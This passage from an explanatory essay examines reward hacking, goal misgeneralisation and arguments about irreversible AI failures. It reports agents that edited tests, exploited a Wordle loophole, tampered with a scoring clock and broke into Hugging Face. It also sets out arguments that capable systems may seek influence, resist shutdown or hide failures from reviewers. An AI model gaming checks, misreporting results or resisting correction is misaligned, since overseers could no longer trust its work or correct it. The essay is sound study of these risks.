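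Across the benchmark, more search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst tenth of results often got worse. When the agents were shown harder tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

The gap that only one run in ten exceeded also grew with the size of the job, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. This trend matters because people give better models bigger jobs. If users switch from small tools to whole systems, a new model might have a smaller gap than its predecessor on every task but a larger average gap in use.

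Longer runs also give an agent more time to find a loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models each played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with a memory that lasted from one game to the next. The environment contained a loophole that revealed the answer. Two models never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The experiment covered one game with twenty runs per model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

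### Do newer models game more?

Researchers disagree about how to read the recent evidence. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, reasoning models have brought more exploitation of rule-based specifications, mostly in coding. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further, concluding from tests in simple grid worlds that hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models rather than a result of particular training choices.

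That conclusion is too strong if it means that developers can do little about the rate. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than the model it replaced, though nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what changed. Google's newer models cheated more often than its older ones, and OpenAI's rate changed little. The record therefore doesn't support a general claim that newer models game either more or less.

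The claim that more capable models game differently has better support. A model trained against a reward model in 2022 could produce confused or padded answers that scored well. Recent agents have edited tests, searched for answer files and interfered with a scoring program's clock. These actions require tools and several steps of planning, which earlier models mostly lacked. They can also do more damage, because an agent that can run commands can change things outside its answer.

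### What people notice and what companies fix

Wiener rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. He thought people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it mattered. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

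Christiano describes failures that are hard to detect. For example, a police force may aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first, the easiest way to do this may be to prevent crime. Later, it may be easier to suppress complaints and conceal its own failures, which removes the information people would need to notice the problem.

Some direct evidence suggests that gaming becomes harder to detect as work becomes more complicated. In ImpossibleBench, language-model judges missed far more of the gaming on large software projects than on short contest problems. This supports the premise for harder tasks, but it doesn't show that more capable models are better at hiding what they do, which nobody has measured well.

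One objection is that companies have commercial reasons to fix gaming. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that fakes its results, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days of release. Gaming can also hold back progress, because a model rewarded for convincing but false proofs is less likely to learn to write real ones. On this view, any company that builds a very capable system will have had to solve much of the problem along the way.

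But companies can fix only the gaming they detect. Suppose a model fakes its results in two ways, each in 5 percent of tasks, and reviewers can recognise only one of them. If retraining eliminates that one, reported gaming falls from 5 percent to zero, but customers still receive fake results in at least 5 percent of tasks. Retraining could even make the other kind more common, if the model replaces the fakes that reviewers catch with ones they miss.

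People eventually discover many fakes, because faulty software crashes and bad forecasts turn out wrong. The commercial objection is strongest when this happens quickly and the customer is the one harmed. It is weaker when the harm takes years to appear or falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Christiano expects people to manage for a while by noticing bad proxies, improving them and adding restrictions. He worries that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to repair unaided. People would then need other AI systems to do the repairs, and would have to judge those systems by measurable results too. No experiment has tested this last step, which depends on how much of the checking people hand over to AI.

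### When the reward is correct

A company that fixed every flaw in its rewards could still train an AI with unintended goals. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. The agent gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted.

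During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the route and continue alone. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and repeatedly lost reward, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

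In training, "follow the other bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to the same behaviour, so the reward, although correct, was the same for both rules. Which rule an agent learns then depends on other factors, such as which is easier to learn. The agent was also trained to predict the expert's position, with no reward for following it, and this may have made following easier to learn.

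This is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues distinguish from a general breakdown. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. A stuck agent loses little reward. The agent paired with the anti-expert could still navigate around obstacles, and it used that skill to reach one wrong sphere after another. A faster navigator would have lost more reward in the same time, so added capability can make this kind of mistake worse.

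More varied training can help. In a simpler game, agents gained a point for each apple, lost one when a monster caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, and kept collecting shields even after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained for 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and learned to go back to collecting apples. The researchers could fix the problem because they knew what to vary, but the designers of Alice's scheduling assistant would have had to anticipate a pandemic.

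It can be hard to tell whether a flawed reward caused a model's bad behavior. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then done the same for a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its human judges to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this, in which case the reward itself was flawed.

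The spheres experiment proves that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, but it can't show how often this happens. The researchers came across the spheres case without designing it, but they built many of their other examples to produce the failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) invited others to add cases to a public list, which will have the same selection problem as Krakovna's list of specification gaming.

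### Do trained systems seek reward?

Some versions of the argument assume that a very capable system will want reward for its own sake and try to take control of whatever supplies it. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) disputes this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes a system's habits during training and need not become something the system pursues.

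The mathematics of a simple training method makes the point clearer. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms his argument covers, the computer changes the policy's parameters θ after an action by

Δθ = α*R* ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. α is a fixed step size, and *R* is the reward that followed. A reward of 2 strengthens the action twice as much as a reward of 1. An action that the agent never tries, such as editing its own reward, gets no direct reinforcement. The policy doesn't need to have access to *R* or represent it.

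Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza. The agent that followed the anti-expert clearly was not a reward optimizer, because it could observe its reward falling and did nothing about it. This supports Turner's view, at least for one fairly simple system.

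In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that learn directly from reward, without a model that predicts the results of actions. That still includes PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. But language models differ from the spheres agent because they have read about rewards and graders and can reason about them before acting. While working on one of METR's tasks, o3 wrote that real training was unnecessary for scoring, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to find out how a scorer worked.

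These cases don't prove that the models want reward. A finished model gets no reward during a test, so it may be following a habit of finding out what the grader checks, which would fit Turner's account. A break-in does much the same harm to its victim under either explanation.

His objection therefore narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. If he is right, people have less reason to expect a system to seize its reward channel. But the boat went round in circles without wanting anything, and the agent in the spheres experiment pursued a wrong goal other than reward.

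### Mistakes that people cannot undo

Wiener's warning applied to machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to step in. Russell gave a reason why capable systems might also resist interference. His essay, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, starts from the premise that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete whatever task it has.

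Christiano adds that training might not remove a system that seeks influence. Performing well is an effective way to gain influence, so such a system would score well for as long as it needed people's trust. Shah and colleagues similarly compare a model that does what its designers want with one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down. If the two behave identically throughout training, they earn the same reward.

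Christiano says he doesn't know how likely systems that seek influence are. One reason for concern is that influence would be useful for many different goals. But training changes a successful policy gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to seek influence. In the worst case he describes, society comes to depend on many influence-seeking systems. A war or natural disaster then causes a few of them to fail, which adds to the disruption and makes more and more of the others fail too.

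The closest experimental evidence about irreversible mistakes comes from a toy world in which Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always raised its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and had no chance to learn from the mistake.

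The agent's skill created the situation that its training had not prepared it for. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly but doesn't show how likely a similar failure is outside a grid. People can often stop an agent that misbehaves and restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They can't always undo what an agent has done to others, but nobody has yet documented a case of gaming from which people could not recover.

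*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, is similarly cautious. For reward hacking, it finds a consistent but weak positive signal in Anthropic's experiment, in which models went from flattery to editing their own reward, and in a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues of specification gaming in reasoning models. The review treats models' ability to behave in these ways as settled, and its main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

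The argument that AI could make irreversible mistakes therefore rests mostly on extrapolation. It is also hard to test, because a convincing demonstration would require the disaster to happen. Even people who take the argument seriously disagree about how much weight to give it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives several reasons for relative optimism. He thinks it is a priori unlikely that any single problem would cut the expected value of the future by 10 percent, and that if one safeguard fails, something else may still prevent a catastrophe.
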